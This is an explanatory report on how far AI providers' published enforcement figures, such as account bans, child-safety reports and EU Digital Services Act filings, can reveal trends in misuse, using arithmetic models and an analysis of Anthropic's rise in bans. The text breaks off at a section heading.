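# Can AI providers' enforcement statistics reveal real trends in misuse?

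## What AI providers publish about enforcement and what makes the numbers move

Companies that offer AI systems to the public, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, enforce their usage rules by closing accounts, removing content, reporting suspected crimes to the authorities and breaking up organised operations. Several publish counts of these actions, which journalists, legislators and researchers treat as evidence of how much people misuse AI. The counts rise when misuse rises, but also when a provider gains users, improves its detection software, tightens a rule or makes more mistakes.

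In January, Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. In July, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. The increase may mean that far more people were abusing Claude. An article in the Chinese technology press, 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), instead noted that only 42,000 of 398,000 appeals had succeeded, and took this as a sign that Anthropic would rather ban many innocent users than miss a guilty one. The low success rate fits equally well with a company that mostly bans the right accounts. Child-safety reports from xAI, the developer of Grok, are ambiguous in the same way. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* read them as evidence both that a filter works and that there is a great deal to filter.

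### Four kinds of published figure

The simplest figure is the number of accounts a provider has closed, sometimes published with how many users appealed and how many won. Anthropic has published all three since February 2025, when it opened its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. In the launch note, Anthropic (2025) also promised to cover child-safety reports and government requests for user data. Its ban count includes accounts closed for breaching the Usage Policy, which forbids harmful uses, as well as those closed for breaching the terms of service or the policy on which countries may use Claude.

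Some AI providers also publish a separate figure, the number of reports they make to authorities. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports through its CyberTipline and passes cases on to the police. Google's *What is CSAM?* describes how Google finds material to report. Software compares each file's digital fingerprint with a list of known illegal files (hash matching), a classifier scores other files for the likelihood that they show abuse, and specialists confirm what the classifier finds. Google also uses reports from users and outside organisations. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 CyberTipline reports, and Anthropic gives 15,079.

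The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to account for their moderation decisions. For AI companies, the law may apply to only part of a product. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers certain features of Claude.ai, and its enforcement data includes blocked web addresses as well as action against accounts.

Finally, providers publish threat-intelligence reports, which describe selected hackers, fraudsters or propaganda networks that they investigated and stopped. The latest, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, from cyber operations to biological misuse. Anthropic notes that these cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse.

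### Who publishes what

Anthropic publishes all four kinds. OpenAI publishes three: child-safety reports, DSA reports for 2024 and 2025, and case reports, which it has issued since February 2024. Its case reports give the number of accounts banned for particular operations, but its transparency page has no total for bans or appeals.

Google and Microsoft publish many numbers, but hardly any cover their AI products alone. *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Google sent NCMEC about 53,000 reports in 30 days, and that roughly 11% of them held at least one file Google's software had tagged as probably AI-generated. The tag also covers pictures made with another company's model and uploaded to a Google service, so the 11% doesn't measure what people do with Gemini. A few numbers about Google's AI products came out through a regulator. According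 to *Google reports 250+ AI deepfake terrorism content to Australian regulator* (Mathew, 2025), Google told Australia's eSafety Commission that in nearly a year it had received more than 250 complaints that people had used its AI to make fake terrorist material, as well as dozens of user reports about child abuse material made with Gemini. These figures count complaints, so they don't show how many Google upheld. Google itself published a case report on the misuse of Gemini in January 2025.

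Microsoft's *Digital Safety Content Report* records 111,931 reports to NCMEC for 2025. It also records 22,651 consumer accounts that Microsoft suspended or restricted over child sexual exploitation. Microsoft reinstated 15.08% of those accounts on appeal. The report lists OneDrive, Outlook, Skype, Xbox and Bing among its services, but does not list Copilot, the company's AI assistant, separately.

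xAI's numbers have reached the public mainly through politics and litigation. Fernández (2026), who heads the company's government affairs in the Americas, told Senator Charles Grassley in April that xAI had filed over 135,000 CyberTipline reports in 2025 and over 127,000 already in 2026. In July xAI sued a Grok user, and its complaint, as Quartz (2026) reported, put the totals at 52,222 accounts taken down and 73,604 reports. That is fewer reports than the letter gave for 2025 alone, so presumably the two documents cover different periods or count different things.

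The best survey of the other providers is Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), though it dates from November 2025. It is part of a scorecard by a non-profit that grades AI companies, and it found that Meta reported every quarter on its social platforms but had nothing comparable for its AI models. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the institute listed no public misuse reports, only Chinese rules that require providers to remove unlawful content and report it, along with user misuse, to the authorities. The Chinese authorities may well hold counts that no outsider sees. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and the French developer Mistral did not respond to the institute's 2026 survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

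AI developers face mild outside pressure to publish enforcement statistics. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, one of which is whether the developer discloses statistics on how it enforces its acceptable use policy. Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu declined to take part. The 2025 edition dropped an earlier indicator about appeals, so a company can now earn the enforcement point by publishing only a count of bans.

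Ranking AI companies by published bans would show how openly they report enforcement rather than how much their services are misused. Anthropic's service would appear the most abused and DeepSeek's, with no published bans, the least.

### What a reader might want to know

Misuse here means any use of an AI system that breaks the provider's rules or the law. The definition covers a ransomware gang as well as a student in an unsupported country who gets help with an essay. An enforcement count is the number of actions, such as bans, removals or reports, that a provider took in a given period.

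People use ban counts to try to answer at least three questions. One is how many people misuse the service. Bans are at best a rough guide to that, because one fraud ring can open thousands of accounts and the provider may never notice most misusers.

Prevalence is the share of all use that is misuse, including misuse that nobody detected. Calculating any share requires a denominator, such as the total number of active accounts or conversations. Anthropic doesn't publish a total number of users alongside its bans, but it gave a different share in the filing for its stock-market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reported that customers who broke the company's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue is an odd denominator for measuring misuse, though, because a single large business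 customer can outweigh thousands of people on free accounts.

Counts are weakest as a measure of how much harm misuse did, because they give every entry the same weight. Of Anthropic's 15,079 child-safety reports, 12,614 came from hash matching, which finds copies of known files. Another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. If those 193 reports doubled, the total would rise by just over 1%, even though the added cases could involve terrible harm to children.

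Three more terms describe how well a provider's enforcement works. The detection rate is the share of real misuse that the provider finds. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged or punished items that really were violations. People easily confuse the last two, but a system with a very low false positive rate can still have low precision. If a system wrongly flags one innocent account in two thousand, and misusers are rare enough, most of the accounts it flags will be innocent.

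### An identity for the count

All of this fits into one line of arithmetic. For account bans in a given period:

C = N[p·d·a·k + (1−p)·f]

C is the enforcement count and N is the number of active accounts. A share p of these accounts belongs to misusers. The provider detects a share d of the misusers and acts on only a share a of those, because some cases wait in a queue or end in a warning. Each misuser it acts on adds k actions to the count. The remaining share of accounts, 1−p, is innocent, and f is the number of wrongful actions per innocent account. It is similar to the false positive rate but counts only false alarms that end in a ban.

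The factor k reflects common events, such as a banned user opening a new account and losing that one too. For child-safety reports, OpenAI explains that it may submit several about the same user or file, and that its total includes supplements to earlier reports. NCMEC told xAI that its reports lacked useful details, and by January 2026 xAI had resubmitted reports for 28,255 users. Fernández did not say whether the totals he gave the senator include these resubmissions. If they do, k rose without any change in users' behaviour.

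In an invented example, a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 0.5%, or 50,000, belong to misusers. It finds and acts on 40% of them (d·a = 40%) and bans each once (k = 1), for 20,000 rightful bans. It also wrongly bans 0.05% of the 9.95 million innocent accounts, or 4,975. The provider therefore publishes a figure of 24,975 bans, with a precision of about 80%.

Suppose the provider then installs a better classifier and d·a doubles to 80%. The count rises 80% to 44,975, although misuse has not changed. The number of misusers who escape has dropped from 30,000 to 10,000, even though the higher count looks like a wave of abuse.

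The table puts this beside some other changes to the same starting point.

| What changes | Misusers | Rightful bans | Wrongful bans | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 50,000 | 20,000 | 4,975 | 24,975 |
| d·a doubles to 80% | 50,000 | 40,000 | 4,975 | 44,975 |
| Each caught misuser returns once and loses the new account too (k = 2) | 50,000 | 40,000 | 4,975 | 44,975 |
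| f rises fivefold to 0.25% | 50,000 | 20,000 | 24,875 | 44,875 |
| p falls to 0.4%, d·a doubles to 80% | 40,000 | 32,000 | 4,980 | 36,980 |
| N doubles, p falls to 0.3% | 60,000 | 24,000 | 9,970 | 33,970 |

Better detection, returning users and a surge in mistaken bans each produce nearly the same published number, about 45,000, but they call for different responses. Precision rises to 89% when detection improves and falls to 45% when mistakes surge, which means more than half of the people banned did nothing wrong.

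The row where p falls to 0.4% shows that the count can rise while misuse falls. There are a fifth fewer misusers, but the count is 48% higher because the provider catches twice the share of those who remain. In the last row, the number of misusers rises by 20% while the share of accounts that misuse the service falls by two fifths, so "misuse is up" and "misuse is down" are both defensible headlines.

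These factors multiply, so moderate changes in each can produce a large jump in bans. If wrongful bans are few, doubling the number of accounts, the detection rate and the number of bans per misuser multiplies the count by eight. Bans can therefore rise eightfold without any single factor rising that much. Anthropic reported a jump of roughly this size, but the arithmetic doesn't establish that it happened this way.

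The identity treats d as a single number, but a provider catches some kinds of misuse far more easily than others. Suppose that half of the 50,000 misusers do something that the provider catches 70% of the time, and the other half do something that it catches 10% of the time. The average is 40%, the same as in the starting point. If the mix shifts to 80% easy cases and 20% hard ones, the average rises to 58% and the count rises to 33,975, even though the total number of misusers and the detection software haven't changed.

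One can also turn the equation round and solve for prevalence:

p = (C/N − f) / (d·a·k − f)

A provider would therefore have to disclose more than C before anyone could estimate misuse from bans. N is often missing, or comes from a different date or product; Wan and colleagues found that usage after release is among the subjects on which AI developers are least transparent. The detection rate and the rate of wrongful bans are even harder to obtain, since the provider itself can only estimate them. Even when N is known, the uncertainty is wide. In the earlier example of 24,975 bans among 10 million accounts, with k = 1, prevalence is 2.5% if the provider catches and bans 10% of misusers and never bans an innocent account. If it catches and bans 40% of misusers and wrongly bans one innocent account in 500, prevalence is about 0.12%.

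## Finding out what was counted: units, scope and reporting rules

A reader has to know what one unit of a count represents, and which products, countries, months and rules the count covers, before asking why it rose. Misunderstanding any of these can easily introduce an error larger than a real change in misuse.

Anthropic published two sets of figures that both cover autumn 2025. Its count of 1.45 million bans is for July to December and covers its products generally. Its DSA report is for May to December and covers only certain features of Claude.ai in the EU. Neither set contains the other, so readers can't subtract one from the other or use one to check the other. The unit can also change within a single series, as when Anthropic switched its child-safety figure from pieces of content to reports between January and July 2026.

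The DSA is a good place to practise these checks, because it makes very different companies fill in the same forms.

### What the law requires

The DSA sorts online services into tiers, with duties increasing from one tier to the next. Tech Coalition's *Guide to Transparency under the EU DSA* distinguishes four. The broadest tier covers all intermediary services. Within it are the tiers for hosting services, which store content from users, and online platforms, which also distribute it to the public. The strictest rules apply to the fourth tier, very large platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

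Article 15 applies to the widest tier. It requires a report at least once a year on five subjects:

- orders from national authorities
- notices from people who think that some content is illegal
- moderation on the provider's own initiative
- complaints from users
- automated moderation, including its accuracy and possible error rate

The provider must break down its own-initiative actions by type of violation, method of detection and type of restriction. Article 24 also requires reporting on disputes that went to an out-of-court body and on suspensions of people who repeatedly post illegal content or file baseless complaints. Under the same article, platforms and search engines must publish their average number of monthly EU users.

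At first each company chose its own format. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates, which became mandatory on 1 July 2025. The templates are plain spreadsheet files with fixed categories, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. Ordinary providers fill them in once a year, and very large providers do so twice.

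Alongside these reports, the Commission has run a public database of individual decisions since September 2023. A hosting service that removes or restricts a user's content must send the user a statement of reasons. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, online platforms must also send the Commission a copy without personal data, but other hosting services need not. The database leaves out the content itself, so an outsider can count decisions but can't check whether they were right.

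A transparency report gives a company's own total for a period. The database holds individual decisions, so one might hope to rebuild that total from them.

In August 2026 the home page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.71 billion statements from 365 platforms over the previous six months. Most of them have little to do with what most people would call misuse. According to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a website that re-aggregates the data, a few marketplaces dominate the volume, and Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month. A jump in the EU-wide total may therefore mean only that Google delisted more products.

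Filtering by country is of limited use because the territory field in a statement shows where a restriction applies, not where the person who broke the rule lives. An earlier study of the database, *Trading nuance for scale*, found that platforms applied 99% of their decisions uniformly across the EU and its neighbours in the European Economic Area.

### Where chatbots and AI search fit

Legislators wrote these categories before ChatGPT existed, with posts, listings and links in mind. But chatbot conversations are private, and the model writes half of each one. The search engine category fits ChatGPT more easily. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and that ChatGPT can now do this. Both the Commission and OpenAI have treated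 ChatGPT as subject to the general duties of search engines since 2024.

OpenAI declared 41.3 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT search for the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold for a *very large* search engine, and 120.4 million for the next six months, as Travel Tomorrow reported. In April 2026 the Commission was still assessing the numbers, according to Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026).

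That assessment is over, and on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. It will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, submit to independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data. These duties have not taken effect yet, so no published figures reflect them.

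The designation may not cover most of what people do with ChatGPT. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives the example of a local election. A request for the candidates' names should fall under the new rules, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission hasn't settled the question.

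Claude remains in a lower tier. Anthropic concluded that its average monthly EU users were "well below" 45 million in the six months to October 2025.

The public database is not currently a source on the misuse of chatbots. Only online platforms must file in it, so a search engine or a private chat service has no duty to. Some parts of AI providers' products do look like platforms. OpenAI's GPT Store, for example, offers the public customised versions of ChatGPT that other users have built, and its developer forum publishes posts. Removing an item from either would seem to require a filing, but such filings would concern store entries and forum posts, not conversations. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions the database in its 2025 DSA report.

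OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search for the six months to 30 September 2026. Dividing OpenAI's moderation actions by this figure would produce a meaningless rate, because the figure covers only search, while the actions also cover ordinary chats, customised GPTs and video generation. OpenAI warns against using the figure for anything but DSA compliance. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the European Commission publishes companies' user counts without endorsing their methods.

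### The filings of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has filed two DSA reports and Anthropic one for 2025. They differ in almost everything a reader would need to hold constant.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 17 February to 31 December | 1 January to 31 December | 1 May to 31 December |
| Days covered | 319 | 365 | 245 |
| Services | ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, GPTs, GPT Store, two forums | ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, GPTs, one forum, the video generator Sora 1 | Features of Claude.ai that fall under the DSA |

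If OpenAI had taken as many actions per day in 2025 as in 2024, its total would still have risen by 14% because the second report covers more days. The second report also includes a video generator that the first did not, and no longer includes a forum. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* cautions that the data may not be comparable between services or periods. The warning is fair, but it conflicts with the reporting format's purpose of making companies comparable.

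The same letter explains what OpenAI counts as an action. If staff hide a piece of content and also close the account behind it, OpenAI records two actions. It lists warnings in the column for suspension of the service. Suppose a user receives two warnings, then shares a forbidden conversation, and OpenAI disables the link and closes the account. That one user adds four actions to the total, two of them listed as suspensions even though OpenAI never suspended the service.

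In its previous report, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's violations and sends the warnings. A small change to that system's settings could therefore substantially change the reported number of suspensions even if users' behavior stayed the same.

OpenAI sorts the notices it receives by what the sender alleged, but acts on whatever violation its reviewers find. For example, someone may report a conversation as fraud and OpenAI may remove it as harassment. Dividing the actions in a category by the notices in that category therefore doesn't give the share of those notices that led to action. Some categories also overlap, so adding them up can count the same entries twice.

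A zero also needs careful reading, because it covers only the category being counted. OpenAI received no orders from EU authorities under the DSA in 2025, but governments may still have asked it for user data. It reports those requests separately, and counted 620 for non-content data, such as account details, in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI recorded all the actions it took on its own initiative in 2024 under its terms of use and none under the law. Its reviewers check content against the company's own rules first, and consider the law only if the content passes and someone has alleged that it is illegal. Child sexual abuse material is illegal throughout the EU, but it also breaks OpenAI's rules, so OpenAI records it as a terms violation. A reader who looked only at actions on grounds of illegality would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had found no illegal content on its own.

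Anthropic says in its overview that the templates are "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai, and doesn't list the features the report covers. Its outside search provider blocked some of the web addresses counted in the data, at Anthropic's direction. A blocked address is information about a website, and perhaps not about any Claude user. If the search provider obtained a longer list of bad sites, the count could rise even if users' behaviour stayed the same.

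Anthropic also describes how it trains Claude to avoid harmful answers, and treats this as separate from the moderation in its report. Claude's refusal to help with a crime may well prevent misuse, but it is not a moderation decision about a user's content. If a model refused more often and left fewer violations for moderators to find, the published count could fall even if just as many people attempted the same crimes.

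OpenAI calls its spreadsheets the authoritative version of the data, but it explains in the letter that warnings count as suspensions, so anyone who downloads only the spreadsheet is likely to misread it. It also helps to record which version of a report one has, because providers sometimes replace them. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) shows that Snapchat's owner published its report for the second half of 2025 on 27 February 2026 and replaced it on 1 April.

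### When a filing failure looks like good behaviour

Social media companies have much more experience with the DSA than AI companies, but their filings are still unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. It compares all 630.27 million statements of reasons that the eight platforms filed in the second half of 2025 with the platforms' first reports in the common templates.

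The researchers looked at user numbers, filing delays, automation, own-initiative actions and actions that followed a notice. They then scored each platform from 1 to 5 on the quality of its reporting. They acknowledge that the scores involve some judgement, but most of the underlying comparisons are simple ones between two numbers that should match but often don't.

In the first 56 days, X filed a handful of statements on four days and none on the rest. It then spread the backlog over the remaining months, with a median delay of 30.9 days between a decision and its filing. TikTok filed nothing on 36 of the 184 days and had a median delay of 17.6 days. Pinterest stopped filing for 16 days in October and caught up the following week.

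The Commission's download files group statements by the day they arrived. A plot of X's statements from these files would show very few in July and most of August, then more in autumn. Violations would seem to have collapsed and then returned, when the main change was in X's filing. Sorting the statements by decision date fixes part of the problem, provided one also waits for late filings. With a median delay of about a month, a tally taken on 31 July would miss more than half of X's July decisions, even without the long gap in filing.

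Sorting cannot recover statements that a platform never filed. The next table compares the platforms' own totals of own-initiative actions for terms violations with the number that Trujillo and colleagues found in the database for the same six months.

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
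| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |

The two sources agree reasonably well for Facebook and Pinterest. But an analyst who used the database for one period and TikTok's own report for the next would find a 53% rise even if TikTok had done the same amount of moderation in both. For YouTube, the apparent increase would be more than a hundredfold. YouTube's two sources agree well on advertisements, at about 49 and 48 million actions. Nearly everything YouTube files in the database therefore concerns ads, and a chart of "YouTube violations" based on it would mostly show rejected ads.

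For actions that followed a notice, the error can be in the opposite direction. Snapchat had 1,755,538 such actions in the database and 2,961 in its report. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that some companies produce the two kinds of data through partly separate processes. The clearest case is X, which received the lowest possible score for its database filings and one of the highest for its report.

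X labelled almost all of its roughly 218,000 statements "synthetic media", while TikTok never used that label. A search of the database for AI-generated content would therefore make X look full of deepfakes and TikTok free of them. The researchers list X's labelling among the inconsistencies in its data and recommend that the Commission have platforms identify AI-generated material separately.

Dividing by users doesn't make the counts comparable. Pinterest filed about two statements per monthly user and LinkedIn about 0.003, a ratio of roughly 600. I doubt that user behavior alone explains a gap that large.

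 The user numbers are shaky as well. YouTube declared 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

Pinterest's figures also show that the misuse counted in a reporting period may have happened earlier. Its median decision in late 2025 concerned content that was 372 days old. Its removals could surge because it reviewed old material, even if new violations had not increased.

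### What the figures can support

DSA data are most useful for questions about procedure, such as how a company detects violations, how quickly it handles notices, how many users complain and how often it reverses its decisions. Even these figures depend partly on how each company applies the definitions when it fills in its entries. For example, the database's home page put the share of fully automated decisions at 42%, but Facebook and Instagram marked none of their entries as fully automated, although their reports described extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its entries as manual, although it made the decisions almost instantly.

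Complaints and reversals are informative because someone outside the moderation team has questioned the decision. In February 2026 the Commission announced that users had contested 165 million moderation decisions in two years and that 30% of these, nearly 50 million, had been reversed (Stieffatre, *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years to challenge 50 million…*). Out-of-court bodies examined more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned 52% of the decisions.

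Neither percentage is the error rate for all moderation decisions. People are more likely to contest a decision they think is wrong, and the few who appeal to an outside body probably have even stronger cases. But many people with good grounds never complain. The 50 million reversals give a rough minimum for the number of mistakes, assuming that most of the reversals were correct.

The Commission also found that platforms took 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, rather than to remove content reported as illegal. The share of content that was illegal could be higher than 1%, because LinkedIn and Pinterest, like OpenAI in 2024, record content that breaks both the law and their terms as a terms violation. Snapchat was the only one of the eight platforms to mark such overlaps systematically, and it did so for 28.9% of its terms-based actions.

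All of these figures start with something that a company, a user or an authority noticed, so undetected violations produce no notices, decisions or complaints. If a platform dismissed half its moderators and its detection rate fell, its DSA figures could all improve.

The templates do include one number that appears to fill this gap, the recall (detection rate) of automated systems. But YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for advertisements. If the first value were literally correct and automated systems took all of YouTube's 30 million own-initiative actions, there would have been about 17 billion violations in six months. More likely, YouTube calculated the two values in different ways. OpenAI's 2024 report gave no error rate under the corresponding heading, only a 42% improvement in its moderation model on an internal test.

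A recall figure also depends on the material the company tests. If the test set contains only items that users or software had already flagged, the figure leaves out violations that both missed. Finding those requires people to check a random sample of all content, most of which nobody has reported.

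## Explaining a jump in banned accounts

Anthropic has published ban counts for four half-years, along with the number of appeals and the number of bans it overturned.

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturned bans | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturns per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
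| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Anthropic's bans fell by 37%, then doubled, then rose 7.9-fold. In the first half of 2026 it banned about 63,000 accounts a day, up from about 7,900 a day in the previous half-year. Appeals rose almost exactly in proportion to bans, but overturned bans rose 25-fold. Anthropic rounds its figures, so the last digit of each ratio is uncertain.

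Anthropic gives no reason for the rise on the page where it published the 11.4 million figure. The total may include some temporary suspensions, because the text under the heading "Banned Accounts" lists warnings, suspensions and terminations as possible actions. It is also unclear whether Anthropic subtracts the bans it overturns, but subtracting all 42,000 would barely change the total.

Other documents, from Anthropic and from outsiders, contain partial clues to the cause.

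### User growth

Claude grew enormously over this period, but Anthropic had not disclosed how many consumers used it by early 2026. Outside estimates ranged from 18 million to 30 million, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions*.

The most detailed figures come from Similarweb, a company that estimates traffic to websites and apps. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that monthly visits to Claude's website rose from 148 million in August 2025 to 203 million in January 2026 and 824 million in April. From May they stayed between 947 million and 969 million.

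If traffic grew smoothly between those months, Claude's site averaged roughly 175 million visits a month in the second half of 2025 and 650 million in the first half of 2026, a 3.7-fold increase. Dividing the 7.9-fold rise in bans by 3.7 leaves a factor of about 2.1 that growth in visits doesn't explain. Depending on traffic in the missing months, this factor could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.9.

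But visits are not accounts, and other measures of growth differ widely. Similarweb also estimates unique visitors and monthly users of the mobile apps. For paying customers, The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) cites an analysis of US consumers' card transactions.

| Measure of growth | Period | Growth | Rise in bans divided by growth |
|---|---|---|---|
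| Visits to the website | Second half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | about 3.7-fold | 2.1 |
| Unique visitors to the website | August 2025 to August 2026 | 6.6-fold | 1.2 |
| Monthly app users | August 2025 to August 2026 | 17-fold | 0.5 |
| Paying US consumers | January to June 2026 | 1.75-fold | 4.5 |

Only the row for visits covers the same months as the ban counts. The August comparisons include growth from after June, so they probably understate the remainder. Even so, the choice of measure makes a large difference, since bans per app user seem to have halved while bans per paying customer more than quadrupled.

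Bans can also reasonably be divided by new accounts instead of active ones. A provider probably catches many abusive accounts soon after they open, so bans may follow registrations more closely than use. In early March 2026 Mike Krieger, a senior Anthropic executive, announced that more than a million people were signing up every day (The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude is adding over a million new users every day*). At that pace, 11.4 million bans amount to less than twelve days of registrations. But it isn't clear how long the pace lasted or how many of the sign-ups were people. A fraudster who opens 20,000 accounts inflates the denominator by 20,000.

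Surveys avoid this problem because they don't count fake accounts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, asked US adults which AI services they had used in the past week. The share who named Claude rose from 3.0% in early March 2026 to 4.3% in early April, though the upward trend was only just statistically significant. This supports the view that real use was growing fast, but the data cover only one month in one country.

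All of Similarweb's figures also exclude use of Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services and through the API, the interface that other software uses to send requests to Claude. If many of the banned accounts were API accounts, the growth in bans shouldn't be divided by the growth in website visits. For the same reason, dividing 11.4 million bans by Similarweb's 111 million monthly visitors doesn't show that Anthropic banned a tenth of its users.

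### New detectors, wider grounds and new checks

Anthropic detects violations with classifiers, versions of Claude that it has prompted or trained to recognise a particular kind of violation. It can run several at once, according to its DSA overview, so adding one for a new kind of violation may uncover accounts that had gone unnoticed for months.

There is good evidence that Anthropic added detection tools around the time of the jump. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, describes several new classifiers for distillation, which here means training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission, and tools for finding large groups of coordinated accounts. Anthropic didn't say how many bans these tools produced.

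Anthropic expanded its detection again in August and September 2026, according to an EconoTimes report on the company's stock-market filing. That was too late to affect the count of 11.4 million, but it may well raise the next one. In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that its estimate of revenue from rule-breaking customers could change as better monitoring finds activity it had missed, and ban counts can change for the same reason.

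A provider can show how much a new detector contributes by publishing that detector's results separately. Anthropic does this for child-safety reports. In the first half of 2026, 2,018 of them came from a classifier that detects previously unknown material. A reader can subtract those reports before comparing the total with a period when Anthropic used only hash matching. Anthropic publishes no such breakdown for bans.

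Wider rules could also have raised the count. In August 2025 Anthropic named only the Usage Policy as grounds for action, and by January 2026 it also named the terms of service and the Supported Region Policy. But Anthropic may have counted regional bans all along and described them loosely. A change in the rules might help explain why bans doubled in late 2025, but it is a poor explanation for the jump in 2026, because Anthropic described the grounds for a ban in identical words on its January and July pages.

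Anthropic may still have enforced the same rules more strictly. This matters most for regional restrictions, because using Claude from a restricted location can itself be a violation. Citing national security, Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. If Anthropic got better at detecting people who evade this restriction, bans could rise sharply with no increase in harmful use.

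The breaches can also be commercial. The revenue estimate in the filing covers customers who violated usage policies or commercial terms, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). A company that resells access without permission might be included even if its own customers only use it for harmless tasks, such as help with spreadsheets.

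Identity checks are another possible cause. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says some users must now verify their identity to use certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. Users can try again if a photo is blurry, so that doesn't lead straight to a ban. But Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that Anthropic may ban people after verification for repeated violations or for creating an account in an unsupported location. The checks could therefore increase bans at first and reduce them later, once banned users find it harder to open new accounts.

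Claude is also for adults only. Anthropic disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor, and asks users to verify their age if it suspects they are under 18 (Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*). If the ban count includes these closures, some of the accounts in it were closed because the user seemed to be under 18, not because of misuse. The published total doesn't show how many accounts Anthropic closed after either kind of check.

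### One operator, thousands of accounts

When abuse is organised, the number of banned accounts is a very poor measure of the number of people involved. In its February announcement, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. To get round regional restrictions, such developers buy access from commercial proxy services, which run large networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 open at once. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

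There were far fewer operators than accounts here. But there may have been more users than accounts, because the network mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A single account could have served many people, most of whom may have had nothing to do with distillation.

The 24,000 accounts are only 0.2% of the 11.4 million, so these three campaigns explain almost none of the jump by themselves. How quickly networks replace banned accounts could matter far more. A network that always keeps 20,000 accounts open would lose about 120,000 in half a year if each lasted 30 days before Anthropic banned it, about 520,000 if each lasted a week, and 3.6 million if each lasted a day. Three such networks whose accounts lasted a day would be enough to produce the entire increase of nearly 10 million bans.

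Faster detection alone multiplies the number of bans by 30, even though the same number of abusive accounts is open at any moment in each case. The account lifetimes in this example are invented, and a network might not be able to replace accounts so quickly.

Such operations evidently continued after February, since Anthropic still listed distillation among the kinds of activity it disrupted up to August 2026. Ordinary banned users can also return, and the stock-market filing mentions replacement accounts as a way to do so.

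### What appeals reveal

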